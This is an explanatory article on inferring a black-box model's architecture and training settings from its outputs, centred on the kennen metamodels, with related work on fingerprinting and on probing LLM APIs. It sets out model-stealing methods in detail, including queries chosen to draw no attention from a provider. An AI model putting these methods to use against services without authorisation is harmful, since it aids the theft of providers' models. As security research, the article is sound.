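# Using Meta-Learning to Infer the Configuration of a Black-Box Model from Its Outputs

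## What can be hidden in a black-box model, and what can be asked of it

Many companies offer machine-learning models as a service, where a customer sends an input over the internet and receives the model's answer. Someone who can send inputs and read outputs, but cannot see the weights, code or training data, has black-box access to the model. Attribute inference means using only the outputs to work out how somebody built, trained or runs the model, such as how many layers it has or which data it learned from. (In privacy research, the same term means guessing facts about people.) One method uses a second model, called a metamodel, which takes the hidden model's answers as input and predicts facts about how that model was built. The hidden model is called the victim model, even when the person querying it is an authorized auditor.

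### Weights, hyperparameters and attributes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of numbers called weights, then applies a simple fixed function to the results. Layer i computes h_i = φ(W_i h_{i−1}), where h_{i−1} is the layer's input, W_i is its table of weights, and φ is the fixed function, called the activation function. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the first list holds the brightness of each pixel and the last has ten entries, one per digit. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs fit the examples.

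Before training starts, developers choose a model's hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, the activation function, the size of each training step, and the number of examples processed at once (the batch size). Training then sets the weights. A large language model has billions of weights, but its main hyperparameters would fit on a sheet of paper, so guessing the hyperparameters is a far smaller job than computing the weights.

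*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin et al., 2017) introduced the term "model attributes" for such facts and sorted them into architecture, optimisation process and training data. It makes sense to add a fourth category for how a provider runs the model, such as the software that serves it.

### What an answer contains

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T), where z_i is the logit of class i and T, the temperature, is normally 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. An interface may return all three probabilities, only the ranking of the classes, or only the top class, which is called a hard label. The ranking contains less information than the probabilities, and the hard label contains less still. For example,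 logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the same ranking and hard label as before, but the probabilities are now 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%.

Attributes can be much harder to infer when a model's outputs contain less detail. With 100 queries to digit classifiers, Oh and colleagues predicted twelve attributes with an average accuracy of 73.4% from full probabilities, 69.7% from rankings and 39.5% from hard labels, compared with 34.9% from guessing. Good classifiers nearly all agree on the most likely digit, so it does little to distinguish them. Surprisingly, the *least* likely digit alone gave 54.4% accuracy.

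A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and repeats the process with the longer text. Users normally see only the text, but some interfaces also return the logarithms of the probabilities, called log probabilities.

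Sources disagree somewhat about how many APIs still return several log probabilities per token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 23% returned between 5 and 20. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, write that most commercial providers now reveal only one, that of the token the model produced. That may be true of most, but *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists an OpenAI interface whose documentation offers up to 20 alternatives at each position. Anyone judging an attack has to check which of these interfaces it needs.

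### Three things to want from a hidden model

Attribute inference finds individual facts about a model, much as a baker might taste a rival's cake and conclude that it was made with butter and not oil. Parameter recovery computes the weights of the model under attack (the victim), up to changes that leave its function the same. This is like working out the cake's whole recipe to the gram. In functional copying, an attacker trains their own model, called a surrogate model, to imitate the victim's answers, as the baker might keep baking until her customers cannot tell the two cakes apart. Functional copying is a form of distillation. The term model extraction covers both parameter recovery and functional copying through queries.

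The aims overlap. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, points out that recovering all of a model's weights also reproduces its behaviour. But a copy can have a quite different architecture from the original. It can also match the original's accuracy without giving the same answers, since two classifiers that are each right nine times in ten may fail on different images.

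Authors classify the targets of model stealing differently. Oliynyk and colleagues group hyperparameters, architecture and weights as exact properties and contrast them with approximate behaviour. *Inference Attacks* (2024) separates parameters, structure and functionality. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) classify the recovery of weights and architecture as "functionality extraction", though they note that it does not aim to replicate behaviour. "Model stealing" can therefore refer to anything from a good guess at the activation function to a working copy of the model.

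### Two meanings of meta-learning

A metamodel is trained on whole models labelled with their attributes, much as an ordinary supervised model is trained on labelled images or sentences. Oh and colleagues, who named their metamodels kennen, call the idea "a classifier of classifiers". A researcher gathers or trains a set of reference models whose construction is known, sends each of them the same queries, and joins each model's answers into one list. With 100 digit images and ten probabilities per image, the list has 1,000 numbers, and it is paired with a label such as "uses ReLU". After training on many such pairs, the metamodel predicts the victim's attribute from the same kind of list.

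Most machine-learning researchers would take "meta-learning" to mean methods like the one in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), which looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task quickly. For each practice task, the algorithm takes a training step from the shared starting weights θ, giving θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the error on that task and α is the step size. It then measures the error at θ′ on fresh data from the task and moves θ to reduce that second error, summed over all the tasks. A kennen metamodel instead classifies each victim from its answers, without retraining. The two approaches share a name because they share an idea. Finn and colleagues write that meta-learning "treats entire tasks as training examples", and a metamodel treats entire models that way.

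Fast adaptation also appears in this literature, mainly as a way to imitate a model. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) use it in an attack where a generator network invents the query images because the attacker has no real ones. In the earlier method they wanted to improve, the accuracy of the surrogate, the attacker's copy of the model, fluctuated widely as the generator changed. It would have been 51.43% if the attacker had stopped after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. To fix this, they train the generator to find a starting point that needs only a few steps of adjustment in each round.

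*Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2020) comes closer to a metamodel. Each practice task consists of the queries recorded during an attack on one known network, so models serve as training examples. The resulting simulator can be tuned to an unknown victim with a limited number of queries, but it does not infer how the victim was built.

### Why answers carry traces

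Many functions do about equally well on the test images, and different training recipes tend to produce different ones, so a digit classifier's outputs can depend on its training. If training always found the one correct function, every good digit classifier would return the same probabilities, and a metamodel could not use them to infer how a classifier was trained.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, measured this on 82 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared a standard network, a ResNet-50, with each of the others and counted the photographs that only one of the two classified correctly. They mostly used models with 74% to 78% accuracy, to limit the effect of differences in skill. The count was lowest when the second model differed only in its random initialization. It was higher with different hyperparameters,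 then with a different architecture, then with a different training objective, and highest with different training data. Combining the predictions of the ResNet-50 (76.5% accurate) and a model called ALIGN (75.5%) raised accuracy to 83.4%, which would be hard to reach if both models failed on the same photographs.

Even two models with identical attributes disagree on some photographs if they were trained from different random starts. A metamodel therefore has to find differences that recur across random starts, which is one reason it needs many reference models rather than one per attribute.

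A model's text also contains clues to its identity and settings. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five 2024 chat models and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Among four sizes of a single model family, Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. Temperature was much harder to identify, with 37.9% accuracy across five settings of one model, against 20% for guessing. The classifier had been trained on thousands of responses from the same models it had to name, so the 97.1% is not evidence that a classifier could infer the size of an unfamiliar model, which is a harder task.

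### Where inference has to stop

If two configurations produce the same distribution of outputs on every query, no amount of training will enable a metamodel to distinguish them. At best, it can predict whichever configuration is more common.

It is easy to build two networks of different sizes that compute the same function. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) enlarges trained networks without losing what they have learned. To widen a layer, it duplicates a unit and its incoming weights, then splits the outgoing weight between the two copies. If the unit outputs 3 and its outgoing weight is 4, it contributes 12 to the next layer. Two copies with outgoing weights of 2 contribute 6 each, so the total stays the same. To deepen a network, *Net2Net* inserts a layer whose weights return its input unchanged. The previous ReLU has already removed the negative numbers, so applying ReLU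 again has no effect. This method of deepening fails for some other activation functions, such as the logistic sigmoid. The function a ReLU network computes therefore doesn't determine its width or depth.

A metamodel that predicts depth must have learned only which functions networks of a given depth tend to compute after ordinary training. This can work very well on victim models that were trained in the ordinary way, but it should fail when a provider deliberately pads a network with extra layers.

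The exact limit depends on the interface. Doubling every logit changes the probabilities but none of the hard labels, so two models that differ only in this way can be told apart if the interface returns probabilities, but not if it returns only labels. Response time also counts as an output. A padded network gives the same answers but has more layers to run, and Ellis and colleagues estimate the depth of language models partly from their response times.

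No one can send every possible query, either. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) checks which model an interface serves by using samples to compare two distributions, a reference P and the interface's Q. With m prompts, a vocabulary of V tokens and answers up to L tokens long, there are m·V^L possible prompt-and-answer pairs, and any real test covers only a tiny fraction of them. The same query can also return different numbers each time. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log probabilities fluctuated around their averages. Failing to find a difference between two models is therefore weaker evidence that they are the same than it sounds.

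### Who asks, and with what

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, what they can do and what resources they have. In attribute inference, the attacker knows the victim model's task and can usually only query the model through its normal interface. Assumptions about what else the attacker knows vary. Oh and colleagues trained their reference models on the same dataset as the victim, but Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DREAM*, consider access to that dataset unrealistic. Beyond the task, they assume the attacker knows only the possible labels, on the reasonable ground that a service typically tells its customers which categories it can return.

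The attacker also needs a list of candidate answers. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) defines architecture inference as picking one member of a fixed set, so a metamodel trained on four activation functions will predict one of those four even when the victim model uses a fifth.

The query budget also limits what can be asked of a model. Oliynyk and colleagues give the example of a service with 1,000 free queries a day, where an attack that needs 3,000 takes three days. Budgets vary widely. The kennen results above used 100 images per victim, while the method of Ellis and colleagues uses a median of about 400 billion tokens per language model. That would cost at least 1.2 million dollars at three dollars per million input tokens, the GPT-4.1 price that Chauvin and colleagues use in their cost estimates.

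Competitors want to know a model's hyperparameters because the right ones can take many expensive training runs to find. For attackers, knowing the architecture helps in choosing a surrogate on which to develop an attack, since a manipulated image that fools one network is more likely to fool another of similar architecture. The same knowledge can also protect people. Oh and colleagues mention altering photographs so that automatic systems fail to recognise the faces in them, which works better for someone who knows what kind of recogniser is in use.

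A customer who pays for a named model cannot see whether the provider has substituted a version with less precise weights to save money, and a regulator who assesses a model once has to assume that the same model stays in service. Chauvin and colleagues note that Grok users on X encountered modified system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text) in three incidents in 2025. Their monitoring method can detect a change as small as one step of additional training, but it does not try to identify what changed. A customer who wants to know whether it was the weights, the prompt or the hardware still has to infer the model's attributes from its outputs.

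## How a metamodel is trained and what it can predict

Training a metamodel requires a large collection of networks whose construction is known. In 2017, Oh and colleagues built one by training networks to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. They chose this task because a network learns it in about five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The networks were tiny, with roughly 16,000 to 2 million weights. They presented the work in 2018 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

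### A collection of digit classifiers

Every network had two to four convolutional layers, followed by two to four fully connected layers and a final layer with one score per digit. A convolutional layer slides a small window, called the kernel, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. A fully connected layer combines all of its inputs at once.

Within this basic structure, Oh and colleagues varied the kernel size (3 or 5 pixels across) and the activation function (ReLU, its variants PReLU and ELU, or tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve). Some networks used max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block of four. Some used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one unit. They also varied the training, using three batch sizes and three optimisers (SGD, ADAM and RMSprop), which are rules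 for turning errors into weight changes. Each network learned from all 60,000 training images, one of two halves, or one of four quarters.

These choices give 18,144 combinations, and with 1,000 random seeds for each there are more than 18 million possible networks. Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 of them, picked at random, which took 40 GPU-days. They then discarded every network with less than 98% accuracy on held-out images, since nobody would deploy a bad digit reader, and kept 8,582. Finally, they grouped networks that differed only in their random seed into ensembles, which answer jointly. This brought the collection to 11,282 models and added a twelfth attribute, whether a model is an ensemble. (Two of the twelve, the number of weights and the amount of training data, follow from the other choices.)

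In the main experiment, 5,000 of these models served as reference models and another 1,000 as victims. Oh and colleagues divided them at random after building the ensembles, so an ensemble could be a victim while one of its own members was a reference model. This overlap may have made the test slightly easier than it looks.

A metamodel could also predict a victim's attributes merely from an estimate of its accuracy. This would help little in this collection, because accuracy varies little with the attributes. Median accuracy was 98.6% for tanh networks and 98.7% for those with each of the other three activation functions. The amount of training data is a partial exception, with a median of 99.0% for networks trained on all the images and 98.5% for those trained on a quarter.

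### A small example with two queries

Suppose someone wants to know whether a digit classifier was trained with dropout, and has six reference models and two images. They record the probability that each model gives to "1" for the first image, which is a 7, and to "9" for the second, which is a 4. The figures in this example are invented.

| Reference model | Dropout | "1" for the image of a 7 | "9" for the image of a 4 | Sum |
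|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 12% | 4% | 16 |
| B | yes | 6% | 10% | 16 |
| C | yes | 9% | 8% | 17 |
| D | no | 7% | 2% | 9 |
| E | no | 2% | 7% | 9 |
| F | no | 4% | 3% | 7 |

Neither image alone separates the models with dropout from those without it. On the first image, model B (with dropout) has a lower figure than model D (without), and on the second, model A has a lower figure than model E. Adding each model's two figures together separates the two groups completely.

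A simple metamodel could compute a score z = 0.4(a + b) − 5, where a and b are the two percentages, and turn it into a probability of dropout with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The score is 1.4 for model A and −2.2 for model F, which gives probabilities of 80% and 10%. Training finds the numbers 0.4 and −5 by starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. An 80% probability of dropout for model A gives a loss of about 0.22, while 20% would give about 1.6.

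The victim answers the same two queries with 5% and 10%. Its score is 0.4 × 15 − 5 = 1, so the metamodel gives a 73% probability that the victim was trained with dropout.

With only six reference models, this rule could easily be a coincidence. It would misclassify a seventh model trained without dropout but with figures of 8% and 8%. The example also fails if the interface returns only hard labels, because all six reference models and the victim would output "7" and "4".

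### Three ways to ask

The simplest of the three kennen metamodels, kennen-o, is the same procedure on a larger scale (the "o" stands for output). It sends 100 ordinary digit images to each model, and a small neural network, the reader, takes the resulting list of 1,000 probabilities and predicts all twelve attributes at once. It has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, followed by a separate final layer for each attribute. The training objective is:

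min_θ E_{f∼F} [ Σ_a L( m_θ^a( f(x_1), …, f(x_n) ), y^a ) ]

Here f is a reference model drawn from the collection F, x_1 to x_n are the query images, and f(x_1) is the model's output for the first image. The reader m has weights θ, and m_θ^a is its prediction for attribute a, whose true value is y^a. L is the cross-entropy loss, Σ_a adds up the losses for the twelve attributes, and E averages the result over reference models. Training looks for the reader weights that make the predictions most accurate across the reference models.

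The second method, kennen-i (for input), has no reader. It searches for a single image that makes a digit classifier reveal an attribute through the digit it names. To detect max pooling, for example, the image should make classifiers with max pooling answer "1" and classifiers without it answer "0". The objective is:

min_x E_{f∼F} [ L( f(x), y^a ) ]

where x must remain a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. This is almost the formula for training a digit classifier. The difference is that the weights of the networks stay fixed while the pixels change, and the correct answer is the code for the attribute. The search starts from an ordinary digit, although random noise or plain grey worked about as well. The finished image means nothing to a person. One image reveals one attribute, so twelve attributes take twelve images, and an attribute can have at most ten values because there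 are only ten digits to name.

The third method, kennen-io, learns the images and the reader together:

min_{x_1,…,x_n} min_θ E_{f∼F} [ Σ_a L( m_θ^a( f(x_1), …, f(x_n) ), y^a ) ]

The only change from kennen-o is the extra minimisation over the images. Oh and colleagues first trained a reader on ordinary images for 200 passes through the reference models. They then alternated for another 200 passes, improving the images for 50 passes and the reader for the next 50.

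Improving an image this way requires gradients, which describe how a small change to each pixel would change a network's output. Computing them requires the network's weights. The kennen-i and kennen-io methods use gradients through the reference models, whose weights the attacker has from training them. No method needs gradients from the victim, which only receives finished images. Since kennen-o doesn't need gradients through the reference models either, it also works on models that are not neural networks, as long as their outputs can be written as lists of numbers.

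Other researchers have used the same approach for different questions. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019) learns a set of images together with a classifier to detect backdoored networks, which someone has secretly trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the input.

### Which attributes the answers reveal

The table gives the percentage of victims for which each metamodel predicted an attribute correctly, averaged so that every value of the attribute counts equally. Kennen-o and kennen-io used 100 queries and the victim's full scores. Kennen-i used one query per attribute and only the top-scoring digit.

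| Attribute | Possible values | Guessing | kennen-o | kennen-i | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 2 | 50.0 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| Dropout | 2 | 50.0 | 94.6 | 77.0 | 95.8 |
| Part of the data used | 7 | 14.3 | 90.0 | 29.3 | 95.6 |
| Kernel size | 2 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 88.5 | 97.7 |
| Activation function | 4 | 25.0 | 80.6 | 43.5 | 88.4 |
| Fully connected layers | 3 | 33.3 | 77.3 | 41.0 | 80.2 |
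| Amount of training data | 3 | 33.3 | 73.8 | 42.6 | 84.8 |
| Optimiser | 3 | 33.3 | 71.8 | 45.7 | 79.3 |
| Convolutional layers | 3 | 33.3 | 67.1 | 54.5 | 80.3 |
| Ensemble | 2 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 60.2 |
| Batch size | 3 | 33.3 | 50.4 | 37.0 | 54.3 |
| Number of weights | 8 | 12.5 | 41.7 | 32.3 | 45.2 |
| Average | | 34.9 | 73.4 | 52.7 | 80.1 |

The metamodel predicts almost perfectly whether a network uses max pooling or dropout. Its 90% accuracy in identifying which part of the training data a network saw may be more striking, because the four quarters of MNIST contain the same kind of digits in the same style. It identifies the quarter from the network's answers to just 100 images. This fits the finding of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues that changing the training data makes two networks' errors differ more than changing the architecture does.

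Batch size and ensembles are hard to predict. About a quarter of the models in the collection are ensembles, and with 1,000 victims in that proportion, guessing would often score three or four points above or below 50%. So kennen-o's 54.0% is only weak evidence that it detects ensembles at all, and kennen-i's 46.5% is indistinguishable from guessing. Accuracy for the number of weights is low, but it is more than three times what guessing among the eight possible ranges would achieve.

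These figures understate how much information the outputs contain. The part of the data a network was trained on determines how much data it was trained on. If kennen-o identifies the right part 90.0% of the time, looking up the size of the part it predicts would give the right amount at least 77% of the time, however the errors are distributed. Its separate prediction of the amount was right only 73.8% of the time. The metamodel predicts each attribute with its own final layer and does not check that the predictions are consistent, so a better-designed metamodel should be more accurate on the same outputs.

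Kennen-i predicted max pooling and kernel size well. Oh and colleagues suggest that a crafted image suits these attributes because both concern how a network handles the spatial layout of its input. Average accuracy was 52.7% with a single crafted image and a hard label, compared with 39.5% with 100 ordinary images and hard labels.

Kennen-io had the best score on every attribute except ensembles, as Oh and colleagues note on their conference poster. Kennen-o did better there, scoring 62.4% when given rankings of the digits.

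The advantage of learned images is less dependable than the table suggests. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) tested a plain version of the idea on small networks that each store one picture of a piece of clothing. The task was to infer the type of clothing. Accuracy was 78.4% with 64 learned queries, but 83.2% with 64 random, untrained ones. The learned queries had overfitted, meaning they fit the reference models too closely and worked less well on new ones. To fix this, they produced all the queries with one shared generator, a stack of purely linear layers that limits how odd the queries can become, and accuracy rose to 86.1%.

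In the MNIST experiments, by contrast, kennen-io outperformed kennen-o on all 100 random sets of images that Oh and colleagues tried. Kennen-io started from real digits and a trained reader, which may have prevented the same problem, but nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

### Why the top answer reveals so little

With only a ranking of the digits, kennen-o keeps about 90% of the gain over guessing that it gets from full probabilities. It keeps about half with only the least likely digit, and about 12% with only the most likely digit.

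A typical classifier in the collection is right on 98.7% of images, so its top digit is wrong for only one or two of 100 queries. Those few errors still carry some information. With only the top digits (hard labels), kennen-o had 30.7% accuracy in identifying which part of the training data a classifier had used, about twice the accuracy of guessing.

The rest of the ranking is freer to vary, because the usual training loss depends only on the probability a network gives to the correct digit and does not directly control how the remainder is divided among the other nine. For a badly written 7, one network may rank "1" second and another may rank "9" second, and the loss penalizes neither choice. Oh and colleagues found that the metamodel's accuracy jumps when the interface also returns the second most likely digit, with smaller gains from each digit after that.

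This suggests that hard labels would reveal more on a task where good models make more mistakes. Work on fingerprinting, which tries to recognise particular models by their answers, provides evidence for this. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) used 35 classifiers of ImageNet photographs. Such classifiers typically misclassify 15 to 30 of every 100 images. The paper also used 1,046 modified versions of these classifiers, made, for example, by removing some weights or compressing images before classification. The task was to identify which original a modified version came from.

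The method was right 92.8% of the time with 100 ordinary photographs and only the top class for each, and 98.2% of the time with 500. Maho and colleagues say that it cannot handle classifiers with almost perfect accuracy, such as the MNIST networks.

More detailed answers from the victim don't always help. When the victim was an exact copy of a model on the list, the top five classes for a single well-chosen photograph identified the original in about 90% of cases, while the top class alone rarely could. When the victim was a modified version the attacker had never seen, the top class alone worked best. In a stricter version of that test, where the method could decline to answer, 100 queries correctly identified the original in 81.3% of cases using the top class and 48.0% using the top five.

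This happens because the method compares two models by recording where a reference class, usually the correct one, falls in each model's list and estimating how often each pair of positions occurs. There are 4 pairs for the top class and 36 for the top five, and 100 queries are too few to estimate 36 frequencies well. Kennen-o avoids most of this difficulty because its metamodel learns from 5,000 reference models how to use the extra detail.

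### More queries or more reference models

Kennen-o's accuracy rose quickly up to about 100 queries and levelled off at around 500. It also rose as the number of reference models grew from 100 to the full 5,000, although the gains became smaller. Oh and colleagues concluded that a larger collection would have raised accuracy further.

Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, offer a theory of why the two resources behave differently. They assume that models differ along a few directions and write the squared distance between two models' answers to a query q as

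d²(f, f′) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ(q) φ_ℓ(f, f′)

where φ_ℓ is how far apart models f and f′ lie along direction ℓ, and α_ℓ is how strongly the query brings out that direction. Some queries bring out nothing. If ρ_ℓ is the share of queries that are useless for direction ℓ, then m random queries all miss it with probability ρ_ℓ^m. Helm and colleagues prove that, once there are enough reference models, the chance that even the best classifier of these answers does no better than guessing is at most

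Σ_ℓ ρ_ℓ^m + γ(n)

where γ(n) is a term that depends on the number n of reference models and shrinks as n grows.

With five directions and 70% of queries useless for each, the first term is 5 × 0.7^10, or about 14%, after 10 queries and about 0.4% after 20. The second term does not depend on m, the number of queries, so extra queries cannot reduce it. In one simulation, each model had ten yes-or-no properties, and its label depended on all ten together. There are 1,024 possible combinations, and with 100 reference models the method performed close to chance however many queries it sent.

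The proof covers attributes with two values, and labels that depend on ten properties at once are an extreme case. Still, the theory matches kennen's results, where adding queries stopped helping long before adding reference models did. This is inconvenient for an attacker, because training another reference model takes far more work than sending another query to a small classifier.

### Queries that attract no attention

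The crafted images of kennen-i and kennen-io look nothing like digits, so a provider who watches for strange inputs could notice them. Kennen-o sends ordinary images, which makes it harder to detect but less accurate, at 73.4% against 80.1% for kennen-io. Oh and colleagues pointed out that a method for choosing the most informative natural images would make a strong attack, but left it to future work.

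With full probabilities, choosing among natural images may help little. When Oh and colleagues drew 100 random sets of digits, the accuracy of kennen-o had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. The choice matters much more with hard labels, because an image that every model classifies correctly doesn't help distinguish them. Maho and colleagues tested this on the simpler task of checking whether a victim derives from one suspected model. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 100 queries, their method recognised 79.4% of true matches using randomly chosen photographs and 95.2% using photographs on which the known models disagreed most.

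Helm and colleagues choose queries for language models in a similar way. They send a trial set of questions to the reference models, measure how much the answers to each question differ, and keep the questions that separate the models best. In one test they used 120 versions of a chatbot for an invented company, some with access to restricted financial or personnel files, and tried to tell which versions had that access. With 80 versions as reference models and questions chosen by this method, the error rate was close to zero after about ten questions. With questions the method ranked as uninformative, the error rate was still above 10% after about twenty. All the questions were ordinary ones about the company, its finances or its staff, so a provider would have had little reason to find them suspicious.

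### From digits to photographs

Training thousands of ImageNet classifiers would have taken far too much computation in 2017, so Oh and colleagues used 19 already trained networks that came with PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The networks belonged to five architecture families: SqueezeNet (two networks), VGG (four), VGG with batch normalisation (four), ResNet (five) and DenseNet (four). In each trial, one network from each family served as a black box and the other 14 were the reference models. With 100 photographs as queries, kennen-o identified the correct family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With 1,000 photographs, its accuracy rose to 94.8%. Oh and colleagues used the predicted family to make attacks with manipulated images more effective.

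The families are not trivial to tell apart, because ResNets alone range from 21 to 156 layers and several VGG and ResNet networks have similar error rates. SqueezeNet is the exception, with an error rate of about 42%, while no other network exceeds 31%.

The result comes from only 19 networks, though. Oh and colleagues averaged 100 trials, but every trial drew on the same 19, so the average is weak evidence of how well the method would work on other networks. When one SqueezeNet was held out, the metamodel had only one other SqueezeNet to learn from. All 19 networks also came from one library. The metamodel could have learned to recognize the habits of whoever trained each family, and the test would not have revealed it.

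The much larger study by Maho and colleagues doesn't settle this, because "family" there means the modified versions of one trained network. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch would have the same architecture as the ResNet-50 on the list but would not belong to its family in that sense. Unlike kennen, the method in this study can also report "none of these". With a threshold that limits wrong identifications of unknown networks to 5%, it identified the right original for 81.3% of known networks after 100 queries and 91.8% after 500.

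Li and colleagues provide better evidence that kennen works beyond digits. They ran it on classifiers trained on cartoon pictures and measured an average accuracy of about 80%, as long as the victim models were trained on the same pictures as the reference models.

### Why it works

Oh and colleagues wrote that the method works surprisingly well and that a full explanation was beyond the scope of their paper, but they offered two kinds of evidence.

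Some attributes show up in the lists of answers even before a metamodel is trained on them. t-SNE places long lists of numbers as points on a flat map and tries to keep similar lists close together. On this map, networks with tanh formed a visible cluster, as did networks trained with dropout and those trained with RMSprop. The crafted images of kennen-io produced clearer clusters for max pooling and kernel size, the two attributes where it came closest to perfect accuracy. Most other attributes formed no obvious clusters, so the metamodel must rely on subtler patterns to predict them.

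Second, the metamodels confused networks with two and three layers, or three and four, more often than networks with two and four. Their errors followed the same pattern for batch sizes and numbers of weights. If a metamodel had merely memorised quirks of individual networks, we would not expect its errors to favour neighbouring values. Oh and colleagues took this as a strong sign that the answers contain real information about quantities such as depth.

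That conclusion is reasonable, but the information about depth may be indirect. Adding a layer also changes the number of weights and probably how confident a network is. A metamodel that used only confidence would also confuse neighbouring depths, and it would predict depth fairly well on this collection. It would fail on a victim model whose confidence had changed for some other reason.

Confidence is a strong cue for some properties. Kahana and colleagues trained a metamodel to predict the accuracy of small image classifiers. They scored it by how closely its ranking of the classifiers matched the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The full metamodel reached about 0.93. A version given only how evenly each answer spread its probability over the classes, and not which classes received it, still reached 0.877. Nobody has reported the same test for dropout, optimiser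 or batch size.

The traces that training leaves are easier to see in a network's weights than in its outputs. *Model Zoos* (2022) published large collections of trained networks and used simple linear models to predict attributes from the weights. These models identified the activation function and the method of initialisation with very high accuracy, provided that all the networks had started from the same random seed. Research on such collections has since become its own field, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) reviews. But a black-box metamodel such as kennen has no access to the weights, and kennen's networks started from up to 1,000 different seeds, so it has to rely on traces that appear in the outputs and are consistent across seeds.

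*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limited number of queries can determine the entire function of a network whose architecture is known. The proof covers networks built from analytic functions, a class of very smooth functions that includes tanh. For a network with q weights, almost any 2q + 1 queries are enough to distinguish it from every network of the same architecture that computes a different function.

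No finite number of queries is enough to determine a ReLU network's function exactly. A ReLU network can output zero everywhere except in a narrow bump, so for any list of queries, two networks can have bumps in different gaps between the queries. Both return zero for every query, even though they compute different functions. Sarangi and colleagues show that enough random queries can still determine a ReLU network's function approximately on inputs like those queried.

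These results are of limited help in explaining kennen. Of its four activation functions, only tanh is analytic. Even for the smallest networks in the collection, with about 16,000 weights, the theorem requires about 33,000 queries, while kennen-o used 100. It needs so few because it only has to sort networks into a handful of groups, which is much easier than determining a function exactly. The theorem also concerns only the function itself, and the mathematics does not guarantee that training settings such as the optimiser and batch size have a detectable effect on that function. The 71.8% accuracy for the optimiser shows that they often do, at least in small digit classifiers, but nobody has yet identified which feature of the outputs reveals the optimiser.

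## When the victim differs from the reference models

In the kennen results so far, the victims came from the same collection as the reference models. A company may have built its classifier with more layers than any reference model has, or trained it with a different optimiser or on different images. The metamodel then has to apply what it learned from one population of models to a member of another. Statisticians call this distribution shift. Helm and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover it, because their proof assumes that the reference models and the victim are random draws from the same distribution.

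### Deeper networks and unfamiliar optimisers

Oh and colleagues tested mild forms of shift by dividing their digit classifiers by attribute instead of at random. In one test, the reference models had two or three convolutional layers and every victim had four. The metamodel had no training examples with four layers, so it could not predict that attribute correctly, and they scored it only on the other eleven.

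Some attributes are harder to predict than others, so leaving one out changes the average. To make the tests comparable, they reported normalised accuracy:

N.Acc = (E.Acc − Chance) / (R.Acc − Chance) × 100%

E.Acc is the average accuracy on the shifted victims, R.Acc is the accuracy when the division is random, and Chance is the accuracy of guessing. All three cover only the attributes scored in that test. A score of 100% means the shift did not lower accuracy, and 0% means the metamodel did no better than guessing.

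Kennen-io, the version that learns its own query images, did worst when the reference models used SGD or ADAM with batch sizes of 64 or 128 and the victims used RMSprop with a batch size of 256. On the ten remaining attributes, guessing gives 35.2% accuracy, and kennen-io reaches 82.8% with a random division, a gain of 47.6 points. In the harder case, its normalised accuracy was 70.0%, which means it kept 70% of that gain and its actual accuracy was about 68.5%.

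The table gives the normalised accuracy in all six tests.

| Reference models | Victims | kennen-o | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 convolutional layers | 4 convolutional layers | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| 2 or 3 layers of each kind | 4 layers of each kind | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| SGD or ADAM | RMSprop | 83.0 | 88.5 |
| SGD or ADAM, batch size 64 or 128 | RMSprop, batch size 256 | 64.2 | 70.0 |
| Two quarters of the training data | The other two quarters | 83.5 | 89.3 |
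| A quarter of the training data | Half or all of it | 81.7 | 86.8 |

Kennen-io beat kennen-o by 3.6 to 5.8 points in every test. This is surprising because kennen-io's crafted images look nothing like digits, and queries tuned so closely to the reference models might work less well on other networks. Oh and colleagues called the result intriguing and left the explanation to future work.

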